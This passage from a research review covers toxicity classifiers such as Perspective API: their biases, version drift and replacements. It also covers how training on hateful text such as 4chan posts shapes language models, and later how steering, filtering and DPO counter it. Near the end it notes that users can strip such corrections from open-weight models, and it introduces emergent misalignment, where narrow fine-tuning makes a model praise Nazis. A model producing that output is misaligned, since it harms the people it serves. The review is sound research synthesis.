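Toxicity classifiers can also make the opposite error and flag counterspeech, which challenges hateful claims. Someone who writes that the charge of Jewish greed comes from medieval stereotypes has repeated the charge to reject it. Philosophers call this mentioning words rather than using them. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested several classifiers on hateful statements and on rebuttals written by human experts. Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20% of the rebuttals as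 hate and missed 37% of the hateful statements. GPT-4 flagged 9% and missed 20%, though the samples were small and the margins of error run from 5 to 9 percentage points.

Gligorić and colleagues also asked the language models whether each text used or mentioned the offending words. Across replies to hate and to misinformation, GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of those it had misclassified as use and 4.5% of those it had correctly classified as mention. This supports their explanation that the errors come from confusing mention with use. In a test of chatbots, the same weakness could penalise a model that quotes a stereotype to rebut it and reward one that politely endorses it.

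### The same text, scored again

Jigsaw sensibly retrained Perspective from time to time, since slurs and coded terms change, but it did not announce every update, and users could not go back to an earlier version. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts through the API in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The text was the same as in 2020, but the number of prompts scored as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed from non-toxic to toxic. The paper reports the fall in toxic prompts as 49%, although its counts give 46%.

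Many of the changes corrected mistakes. The opening of a sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and a description of an Indonesian football club, whose name includes an English sexual term, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The biggest rises were for prompts with swear words that the older version had missed, often in unusual compounds. So the new version was probably more accurate, but its scores weren't comparable with the old ones.

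This affected HELM, a benchmark from Stanford that adds language models as they appear. HELM scored each model's output once, when the model joined, so its table mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of all 37 models in April 2023. This changed the values for 13 models on HELM's main toxicity measure and produced 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its share of toxic output fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. The models ranked as least toxic were little affected, and the changes were mostly further down the table, where the gaps between models were small.

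Scores for methods that make models less toxic had the same problem. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored text from one recent method, UDDIA, its expected maximum toxicity dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%. A team that scored its own method in 2023 but copied a rival's result from an older paper could have reported an improvement that came entirely from changes in the classifier.

Rescoring only the continuations doesn't fix this. It made models look less toxic than when Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the prompts, particularly on toxic prompts. Under the 2020 labels, the "toxic" group still contains thousands of prompts like the one about arthropods, which are unlikely to lead a model to write abuse.

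### Dialect, group names and reclaimed slurs

Classifiers also give some groups' ordinary speech higher scores. The best-known case is African-American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, describes two studies from 2019. One found that models trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in the dialect. The other, by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter posts and found racial bias in all of them. Both studies tested academic classifiers, but Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective also flags the dialect too often.

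One likely cause of Perspective's bias is the people who label the training data. The review also describes a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African-American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were, so outsiders can measure the bias but can't tell whether the annotators explain it.

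The names of groups also raise toxicity scores, because most mentions of a group in the training data may be abusive. ToxiGen's researchers balanced their dataset for this reason. In HateXplain, one of the four datasets in *Lost in Moderation*, 85% of the sentences with neutral names for marginalised groups had a hate label. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic.

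Jigsaw seems to have reduced this problem more than its competitors. In the samples of false alarms that the auditors read, group names in neutral sentences caused 6% of Perspective's, compared with 15 to 27% for the other four services. Slurs in sentences that weren't hateful caused 23% of Perspective's, the highest share of the five. These are shares of each service's errors, not error rates. The auditors also judged that 13% of Perspective's supposed false alarms were hateful, so in those cases the classifier was right and the dataset label was wrong.

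Reclaimed slurs and mock insults can raise a toxicity score. A 2021 study of prominent American drag queens found that Perspective rated a significant number of their Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Many trans and non-binary people use mock rudeness with one another to build solidarity, according to *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024).

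Dorn and colleagues tested whether language models handle slurs better when they know who is speaking. They took 109 tweets by non-binary users and made versions of each with various slurs in place of the original. Six gender-queer annotators judged each version twice, once as if the author belonged to the group the slur targets and once as if the author did not. The language models did worst on texts that themselves suggested the author belonged to that group, with an F1 of at most 0.24. Step-by-step reasoning about the author's identity helped only a little. The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, using tweets that another classifier, Detoxify, rated as highly toxic, so the models' error rate on everyday posts would be lower.

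Wrongly flagging posts as toxic can harm the people who wrote them. Dorn and colleagues point out that online communities can be vital for trans and non-binary people who live where local support is scarce, and losing posts or accounts cuts them off from those communities. *Lost in Moderation* cites research in which the wrongful removal of posts about disability led disabled people to censor themselves and withdraw from the sites. False alarms on counterspeech can also lead platforms to remove a targeted group's replies while leaving up a politely worded attack.

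When Perspective gives a post a high score, the site decides whether to delete it, send it to a moderator or do nothing. Ghimire (2025) argues in *How AI Fails* that the site's seemingly neutral choice of cut-off score is more worrying than the biased score itself. Audits of classifiers show whose posts are at risk of removal, but not how many people have had posts removed.

The same bias can distort research on chatbots. A developer can lower a model's toxicity score without making the model less hateful, by training it to avoid a dialect or to say as little as possible about gay people.

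### Languages and countries

*Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) reports that Perspective gave a score of 0.10 to a short English sentence containing a common Hindi obscenity spelled in Latin letters. With the English equivalent of the obscenity, the sentence scored 0.97. This tested English as many Indians write it online, not Hindi itself, though that distinction matters little to an Indian user targeted with the word. Perspective also gave 0.74 to a sentence calling someone a Tamilian and 0.17 to the same sentence with "Californian".

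To find such words, Ghosh and colleagues searched 73 million tweets from seven countries for words that were unusually common in tweets with high scores. They replaced "person" with each word in 33 template sentences and recorded how the score changed. They then asked people in each country how offensive the words were. In India, people rated the words that seemed to raise scores wrongly, such as "muslim" and "feminist", as no more offensive than words that barely changed them. In Nigeria, people rated the score-raising words as more offensive, so the classifier sometimes matched local opinion. Jigsaw has retrained Perspective since 2021, so the exact scores may have changed.

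Toxicity classifiers can also be biased against a whole language. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, found that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. If a test using Perspective finds a chatbot more toxic in German than in English, the difference may come from the classifier rather than the chatbot.

### One classifier at every stage

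These errors might go unnoticed without an independent check, because Perspective was often used to evaluate systems it had helped build. In 2023, Tech Brew reported that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it both to evaluate their models' output and to remove harmful text from training data, according to Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw. Researchers also trained other classifiers on data labeled with Perspective scores, then used Perspective to evaluate the results. DExperts, a method for making generated text less toxic, relied on Perspective for both labels and evaluation.

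Suppose a body of training text contains polite racist essays with toxicity scores of 0.1 and harmless posts in queer slang with scores of 0.8. A filter set at 0.5 deletes the slang and keeps the essays. A model trained on the remaining text can write polite racism fluently but has had little exposure to the slang. When Perspective scores this model's output, the racism gets low scores and there is little slang to flag by mistake. The model looks safer because the filter and Perspective make the same errors.

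Hartmann and colleagues argue that this loop amplified Perspective's mistakes across the field. The mechanism is plausible, and they document each of its stages, but they acknowledge that they have not measured the size of the effect. Automated filters disproportionately remove African-American English, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, according to research cited in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026).

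Reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during post-training, can pass on a similar bias even if nobody involved has used Perspective, so changing the grader would not remove the bias from the other stages. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on African-American English than on what the researchers call White Mainstream English, and frequently preferred the latter.

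### The case for Perspective

Critics know so much about Perspective's faults partly because Jigsaw published so much about it. Jigsaw released training data, code, descriptions of its models and its own tests for bias, and ran a public competition to reduce the bias it had found. It also took part in a study in which annotators could see the comment before the one they were rating. It advised websites against full automation and recommended human review. Hartmann and colleagues concede that the amount of criticism doesn't show that Perspective was worse than tools nobody can inspect. In the 2024 audit, a separate Google moderation service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, half of which were benign.

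Perspective also did well compared with academic classifiers on real posts. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had people label 240,000 tweets chosen at random from one day in September 2022. They ranked the tweets by each classifier's score and measured average precision, which is higher when the hateful tweets are nearer the top. A perfect ranking would get 100%, and a random one about the share of all tweets that are hateful, which was 0.4% in English.

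| Tweets | Perspective, random tweets | Best open-source classifier, random tweets | Perspective, academic datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 10.1% | 9.0% | 58.9% |
| French | 37.7% | 16.0% | 40.1% |
| Spanish | 34.1% | 11.6% | 50.9% |
| German | 18.8% | 19.3% | 53.6% |
| India (English-speaking) | 42.9% | 7.8% | 61.9% |
| Nigeria (English-speaking) | 8.6% | 30.9% | 44.1% |

Perspective outperformed the open-source classifiers in every language except German, and did far better than two small general-purpose language models on English, French and Spanish tweets. It did much worse on Nigerian tweets than a classifier whose developers had used largely the same definition of hate speech as the HateDay annotators. The gaps between Perspective and the open-source classifiers in English and German are too small to show much, since only about 80 of the 20,000 English tweets were hateful.

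Tonneau and colleagues used the "identity attack" score, so their results do not justify treating general toxicity as hate, as many papers do. The figure of 10.1% is also low in absolute terms, partly because offensive tweets that attack no group are far more common than hateful ones and often score as high. To catch more than 80% of hateful tweets with the best available classifier, human moderators would have to review at least a tenth of everything posted.

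### Closure and replacements

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes Perspective's closure on 31 December 2026 to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw will not help users migrate. Discourse's *Google Perspective API*, a page for users of its forum software, recommends moving to general language models.

Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to rerun old experiments with it, so Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million snippets of text from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts. They collected the scores between May and August 2026 and recorded the time of each query, because Perspective doesn't report which version of its model is running. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which researchers must get from the original datasets. Researchers can use the archive to compare a new classifier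 with Perspective on the same texts, but not to score new text.

Hartmann and colleagues assess the main replacements against a list of requirements but do not test the tools themselves. Detoxify is a free open-source classifier. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free online service, like Perspective. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are open-weight guard models.

| Tool | Who defines what it flags | Can researchers fix the version? |
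| --- | --- | --- |
| Detoxify | Jigsaw, through the data from its public competitions | Yes |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | OpenAI, in 13 set categories | No, the model behind the "latest" label can change |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Whoever writes the policy in the prompt | Yes, if they also keep a record of the prompt |

Detoxify is the closest substitute for Perspective and shares its origins. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent. Ghimire found that one of its models gave African-American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high as Standard American English on average, and "identity hate" scores 8.8 times as high. Cut-offs vary here too. *ShareChat* (2025), a study of chatbot conversations, counts a message as toxic if its Detoxify score is above 0.1.

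OpenAI's endpoint is probably better than Perspective at recognising implicit hate. *Lost in Moderation* reports that OpenAI's endpoint missed 33.2% of ToxiGen's toxic statements and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the benign ones, while Perspective missed 75.4% of the toxic statements. The 33.2% looks like an error, because the accuracy reported beside it implies a miss rate of about 54%, but either rate is lower than Perspective's. *Optimus* (2025) found a smaller gap on other data, with an average F1 of 74.5% for OpenAI and 70% for Perspective. Both results may be out of date. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of gaming communities, describes the endpoint's current model as distilled from GPT-4o and supporting nearly 40 languages. OpenAI can replace that model at any time, and Perspective's scores drifted because its models were replaced in this way.

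Guard models follow a written policy, so they could avoid confusing hate speech with toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues object that this lets whoever writes the prompt define hate speech, and that researchers track prompts no more carefully than they tracked versions of Perspective. That is a fault in research practice more than in the models, and publishing the prompt with the results would largely fix it.

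A classifier that is better at detecting implicit hate may still be more likely to flag a group's own harmless speech. *SLAyiNG* (2025) ran two classifiers on harmless examples of queer slang. A filter trained on Jigsaw's data flagged 7.81% of them as toxic, while a classifier trained on ToxiGen, chosen for its strength on implicit hate, flagged 31.16%.

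## What training on hateful text does to a model

A model trained on hateful text writes hateful text because training consists of imitation. For a training text of $n$ tokens, the algorithm adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce a quantity called the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each token that comes next. A token the model gave a 1% probability adds 4.6 to the loss, and one it gave 50% adds 0.7. The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true, kind or legal, so a slur in a forum post is scored the same way as a verb in a recipe.

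### What the model picks up

When a sentence on the web at large begins with the name of an ethnic group and the word "are", the next words might be about where these people live or what language they speak. On a racist forum, they are more likely to be an insult, and training a model on the forum's posts shifts probability from the harmless continuations to the insulting ones. The training changes the model's parameters, so it can affect the reply to any prompt, even when the user isn't hostile and doesn't ask for hostility.

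Vocabulary is the most visible thing a model copies. The posts on /pol/ are full of slang and coded terms, including a Jewish word for non-Jews that the board uses mainly in antisemitic conspiracy theories. A general-purpose model has seen less of this language, and its abuse tends to be repetitive. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *So let's replace this phrase with insult*, compared abusive sentences written by people with ten sets written by general-purpose models. The machine sets contained slightly fewer distinct insults than the human set (between 293 and 386, compared with 390), but the difference in repetition was much larger. One model used a single swear word more than 15,000 times, while the most common one in the human set appeared about 6,000 times. These were ordinary insults rather than hate speech, but the result fits the idea that a model needs a community's own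 posts to learn its vocabulary.

A model can learn a hateful community's tone, which groups the community attacks, what it accuses them of and which topics provoke it, and can express all of this in words that no blocklist contains. When Gehman and colleagues stopped GPT-2 from producing any word on a long list of profanities and slurs, its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell only from 0.48 to 0.43. Most of the prompts that had led to toxic text therefore still did so without the listed words.

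Adding instructions that ask for hostility to the training data may make the hostility easier to contain. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 24,000 replies from a Reddit debating forum, chosen for being both persuasive and toxic. The researchers added an instruction to write a mean or harassing response, hoping the model would associate the hostility with the instruction and behave better without it. The wording mattered, and an instruction to write something that would trigger a moderation system did not work. Forum posts normally come with no such instruction, so a model trained on them learns hostility as the ordinary way to continue a text.

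### A controlled test with GPT-2

It is hard to tell from a finished model how much of its toxicity comes from its training text. Gehman and colleagues estimated that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data were toxic, and found that users had shared at least 63,000 of the documents on Reddit forums since banned or restricted. But GPT-2 differs from other models in many ways besides its data.

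To isolate the effect of the data, RealToxicityPrompts further trained two copies of the small version of GPT-2 in the same way but on different documents. One copy got roughly 152,000 documents from the most toxic 2% of about eight million web documents, ranked by Perspective score, and the other got the same number from the least toxic 2%. The two sets had average scores of 0.59 and 0.02. The table gives toxicity probability over 25 generations.

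| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, unchanged | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| GPT-2, trained further on toxic documents | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2, trained further on non-toxic documents | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The no-prompt column shows most clearly that a model can produce toxic text without a toxic prompt. Every generation in it starts from the same empty context, so solving the formula $1-(1-p)^{25}$ for $p$ gives the actual rate of toxic text in single generations. The rate is about 1.6% for the unchanged model, 10% after toxic training and 0.4% after non-toxic training. For non-toxic prompts, the formula gives only minimum rates, which are 2.6%, 5.7% and 1.0% for the same three models.

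Each generation was at most 20 tokens long, and a document can be toxic as a whole without containing abuse in every sentence. This helps explain why the figure was no higher than 10% for a model whose latest training documents were nearly all toxic. The model had also kept much of what it learned before. For the same reason, the copy trained on clean documents became less toxic but still produced toxic text for 23% of the non-toxic prompts and 59% of the toxic ones.

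The extra training made the two copies write differently from each other but barely affected their general competence. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures how poorly a model predicts text. On ordinary web text, it was 18.0 for the unchanged model, 18.5 after toxic training and 18.6 after non-toxic training.

This experiment is still the cleanest early evidence that hateful or abusive training text causes abusive output. Its main weakness is that it used Perspective both to select the training documents and to score the results. It therefore shows that a model learns whatever Perspective detects, which is mostly open abuse, and provides little evidence about polite prejudice.

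### GPT-4chan and its "truthfulness"

Kilcher used the same principle on a much larger scale to make GPT-4chan. He started with GPT-J, an open-weight model that could already write general English, and fine-tuned it on 3.5 years of /pol/ posts from a dataset that Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) had published with *Raiders of the Lost Kek*. The board deletes old threads, so the researchers' software checked it every five minutes and saved each thread once it was no longer active. Between June 2016 and November 2019, they collected 134.5 million posts, about half of them from the United States. They hoped others would use the collection to train hate speech classifiers and to study how material spreads from 4chan to the rest of the web.

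Kilcher's model got its grammar and general knowledge from GPT-J and its voice from the posts. Kilcher said the model had captured the board's offensiveness, its nihilism and its "deep distrust of any information whatsoever". *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) cites a user who typed only "hi" and received a rant about illegal immigrants. This is one anecdote, but it is what we would expect from the GPT-2 experiment.

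Kilcher also claimed that GPT-4chan was more truthful than GPT-3. It had scored slightly higher than GPT-3 and GPT-J on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. *TruthfulQA* (2021), the paper that introduced the test, describes it as a measure of "imitative falsehoods", false statements that models learn because people often write them. A high score does not show that a model is truthful about specialised subjects.

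In The Gradient, Kurenkov gives a more mundane explanation for the score. On the multiple-choice version of the test, all three models did worse than random guessing because popular misconceptions led them to wrong answers. Suppose guessing gets 25% of the questions right and a model misled by misconceptions gets 20%. Any training that makes the model's answers more random will raise its score towards 25% without teaching it anything true. Kurenkov argues that fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings of characters would have improved its score even more.

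GPT-4chan also did better on the version in which models write their own answers. But this version counts an answer as truthful if it contains no false claims, so refusals and irrelevant remarks pass. A model may get credit for answering a health question with an unrelated complaint. In addition, the grader, a GPT-3 model, had probably been trained on few answers in the style of /pol/, so it grades them less reliably.

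Kurenkov's explanation is likely but untested, since nobody seems to have run the comparison with random strings. Vee considers the score a legitimate criticism of the benchmark, which rated a blatantly toxic model above inoffensive ones, and credits Kilcher with making that point, but Kurenkov found no place where Kilcher had presented the result that way. Either way, the score is evidence about the test, not about the honesty of 4chan's users or of a model that imitates them.

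### Removing toxic text before training

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested whether removing toxic text from pretraining data makes models less toxic. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on differently filtered data. For one group of models, they used Perspective to score the documents in C4, a large collection of web pages, for toxicity and removed those above a chosen cut-off. They also tried removing the least toxic documents instead.

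They measured how often each model produced toxic text, using the RealToxicityPrompts procedure with 25 continuations. They also fine-tuned each model to recognise toxic text and measured how well it did. The recognition score is the chance, in percent, that the model rates a randomly chosen toxic text as more toxic than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 50. One of the recognition tests, DynaHate, was designed to be hard for classifiers.

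| Documents removed from C4 | Share of C4 left | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Recognition, ToxiGen | Recognition, DynaHate (round 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least toxic (score below 0.06) | 92.2% | 87.8% | 49.6% | 91.4 | 85.7 |
| None | 100% | 84.6% | 41.8% | 91.1 | 84.2 |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | 71.3% | 34.8% | 90.5 | 82.8 |
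| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | 65.2% | 30.0% | 90.5 | 81.9 |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | 55.0% | 19.8% | 90.2 | 75.6 |

The strictest filtering of toxic text from the training data more than halved the probability of toxic output on non-toxic prompts. Filtering also made the models worse at recognising toxicity. A model trained on little abusive text has fewer examples to learn from, which matters if it moderates a website or has to refuse hateful requests.

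Filtering reduced toxic output far more than it reduced the model's ability to recognize hateful text. With a filter cut-off of 0.5, the probability of toxic output on non-toxic prompts fell by more than a quarter, while recognition fell by 0.6 points on ToxiGen and 2.3 on DynaHate. Only the strictest filter seriously impaired recognition, mainly on DynaHate. A company can also use separate models for writing and moderation, and train only the moderation model on unfiltered text.

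The filtered models also did worse at question answering. Their average performance on 27 or more datasets fell by 2.0% with a cut-off of 0.5 and by 2.7% with a cut-off of 0.3. Longpre and colleagues note that having less training data might explain the drop. But that can't easily explain why performance rose by 1.7% when they removed the least toxic documents, which also reduced the data. They trained each model only once, so differences this small could be partly luck.

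One plausible reason toxic documents might be useful is that, in C4 and the Pile, another large training collection, they were longer than average and scored higher for text quality. Books ranked near the top of the Pile for text quality but were also its most profane and sexually explicit material, so a toxicity filter deletes novels with swearing and sex along with racist rants. Removing the books reduced toxic output by 6.2% but also reduced question-answering performance by 2.7%.

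Longpre and colleagues conclude that during pretraining, developers should prioritize a model's ability to recognize toxic text, and rely on later methods to keep it from producing such text. This advice makes sense only if those methods work well on a model trained on a lot of abusive text.

### The argument for adding 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that these methods work better on such a model. A model turns each token it processes into a long list of numbers, called activations, which one can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds roughly to a direction in this space. Activation steering changes the activations as the model writes, in this case pushing them away from the toxic direction.

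The difficulty is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. It can't put every direction at right angles to all the others, so some overlap, a situation researchers call superposition. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\left|v_i\cdot v_j\right|,$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to every other, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another.

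High entanglement makes steering less precise. Suppose a developer changes the activations $h$ to $h-\alpha v_i$ to suppress concept $i$. The amount of concept $j$ then changes by $-\alpha\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$. If the overlap $v_i\cdot v_j$ is 0.8, removing ten units of toxicity also removes eight units of something else, perhaps the ability to discuss religion, compared with one unit if the overlap is 0.1.

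The argument is that when a concept is rare in the training data, the model's internal representation of it overlaps with those of more common concepts. Training on more toxic text would give toxicity its own direction in those representations, which a developer could then subtract with less damage to the other concepts.

Li and colleagues first tried the idea on a tiny model that had to learn twelve patterns with only four dimensions. For $N$ patterns and $M$ dimensions, geometry sets a minimum for the largest entanglement:

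$$\max_i\mathcal{E}_i\geq\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}},$$

which is about 0.43 here. The patterns in the model were much more entangled than that, typically at about 0.8. Those that the researchers had made rare were worse still, and their entanglement fell towards 0.8 as examples of them became more common.

The researchers then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Each version received the same amount of text from C4, plus enough posts from the 4chan /pol/ dataset to make up between 0 and 25% of the total. They trained each mixture twice. To test whether the models had learned a clearer concept of toxicity, they trained simple classifiers on the activations of each attention head, a component that carries information between tokens. On average, these classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the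 one with none. More importantly, the 4chan model had more heads whose classifiers were very accurate, and steering acts only on the best heads.

The main experiment compared the clean model with one trained on 10% 4chan data. Perspective rated the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the average loss per token on ordinary web text, where a higher figure means the model predicts that text less well.

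| Model and treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean, untreated | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean, civil prompt | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, untreated | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, civil prompt | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
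| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model on both sets of prompts. With each of the four treatments, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment, on both sets. The gap was widest with strong steering on ToxiGen, where the 4chan model scored 2.6 and the clean model 19.8. Raising the share of 4chan data above 10% did not make steering more effective.

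### How well the result holds up

The strong-steering comparison favors the 4chan model, because strong steering damaged its language far more than the clean model's. The 4chan model's loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23 (perplexity from 13.7 to 25.3), while the clean model's rose from 2.60 to 2.88 (perplexity from 13.5 to 17.8). A model that writes worse may score low on toxicity partly because its output is too incoherent to be offensive.

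Comparing the models at similar losses is fairer. The 4chan model with medium steering had a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 with strong steering. At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The case for 4chan data is stronger with milder interventions. With weak steering, the 4chan model matched or beat the clean model with medium steering on both sets of prompts, at a lower loss. A civil prompt also worked better on the 4chan model, with no difference in loss.

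The damage from strong steering doesn't fit well with the entanglement argument, which predicts fewer side effects in the 4chan model. It doesn't refute the argument, because the same nominal strength might affect the two models by different amounts. But Li and colleagues measured entanglement directly only in the tiny model. In Olmo-1B they measured how accurately a classifier could detect toxicity, and a concept can be easy to detect even when its direction overlaps with others. Their results show that steering often worked better after training on 4chan, but the reason is less certain.

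Most companies also don't use steering to make chatbots civil, so the results for ordinary post-training matter more. The 4chan data helped supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, only a little, but it greatly helped direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

| Post-training | 4chan share | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
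| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 0% | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 10% | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

The DPO result is probably the best evidence in the paper for adding toxic data, since toxicity fell sharply on both sets of prompts while loss barely rose. The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. Li and colleagues used an automated method to search for prompts that would make the models comply with 200 harmful requests. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. The difference of 15 requests could easily be due to chance.

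The study's design limits what a developer can conclude. The researchers picked the 10% mixture because it did best under steering on ToxiGen, then reported its ToxiGen scores, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. They measured toxicity only with Perspective, which misses most of the implicit hate that ToxiGen focuses on. The models were also too small to show whether 4chan data harms general ability. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of knowledge, they scored between 31% and 33%, while guessing would score about 25%.

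Li and colleagues added posts from one extreme forum to a collection that others had already filtered. They describe their work as a "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic text, but that is a different choice. A developer who decides against filtering keeps the swearing, fiction and scattered abuse of the ordinary web, which may affect a model differently.

The benefit also depends entirely on the correction. Without it, the 4chan model scored 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, nearly 50% higher than the clean model. Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the steering or reverse its direction, and can fine-tune away the effects of DPO. Li and colleagues cite research showing that post-training bypasses a model's capacity for toxic text without removing it, and they reason that developers might as well make that capacity easier to control. The same research supports the opposite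 conclusion for a model that anyone can download, because users can restore the capacity that the correction bypassed.

### Larger models and other remedies

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the 4chan experiment on a larger model. Related work gives some reason to think the benefit is real and some reason to doubt it would persist at commercial scale.

The closest support comes from *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026), which compared two copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. One copy trained on ordinary web text, and the other on harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and critiques or revisions of them. After identical instruction training, the two copies refused harmful requests about equally often. General preference training then lowered the refusal rate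 by 24.0 percentage points in the copy trained on unsafe drafts and by 32.2 points in the other.

This supports the idea that early exposure to harmful text can make the effects of later safety training last longer. However, the harmful text came with criticism, unlike posts on /pol/. The protection appeared only when the safety text came last, and it almost disappeared when the 500 million tokens were a tiny fraction of the earlier training, as they would be for a commercial model trained on trillions of tokens.

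Other experiments cast doubt on the claim that a model must be trained on a kind of text before developers can control how it handles that text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from pretraining data and could still align the resulting models on medical subjects. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which also counts against the claim. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained on unfiltered data with models trained on data from which discussion of AI had been filtered out. The gap in misaligned behaviour largely disappeared after post-training, so filtering may make less difference, good or bad, to a finished model. Neither experiment tested hateful text, and removing medical knowledge may have different effects from removing a hostile tone.

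Developers can also label toxic text instead of deleting it or leaving it as it is, so that the model learns to tell toxic from civil writing and can be prompted to produce the civil kind. Gehman and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 and reduced toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts only from 0.48 to 0.44. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, a later labelling method lowered the ToxiGen score to 19.0 but hardly changed the score on RealToxicityPrompts.

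*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) proposes having a language model rewrite toxic passages in civil language before training. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) instead leaves the text unchanged, but estimates how much each token contributes to toxic output and suppresses the influence of those that contribute most during training. The paper reports up to ten times less toxicity than in untreated models and up to three times less than with methods such as DPO, for both implicit and explicit toxicity. A much smaller model can make the estimates, which reduces the computation needed.

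All these methods depend on a developer who wants a civil model. They offer less protection against someone who wants a hateful one and can start from a finished open-weight model. Rathi and Radford found that their largest filtered models would need thousands of times more computing power to catch up in medicine. Hostility is probably easier to restore than medical knowledge, because it is largely a matter of style and choice of target. About 152,000 documents were enough to raise GPT-2's rate of unprompted toxic text sixfold.

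## Whether harmful training spreads beyond its subject

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples teaches it to imitate them, but can also make it produce a broad range of other harmful output. Researchers call this broader effect emergent misalignment. They have good evidence that training on data that contains no hateful text can make a model praise Nazis. It is much less clear whether training on hateful posts makes a model dangerous on other subjects.

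### The insecure-code experiment

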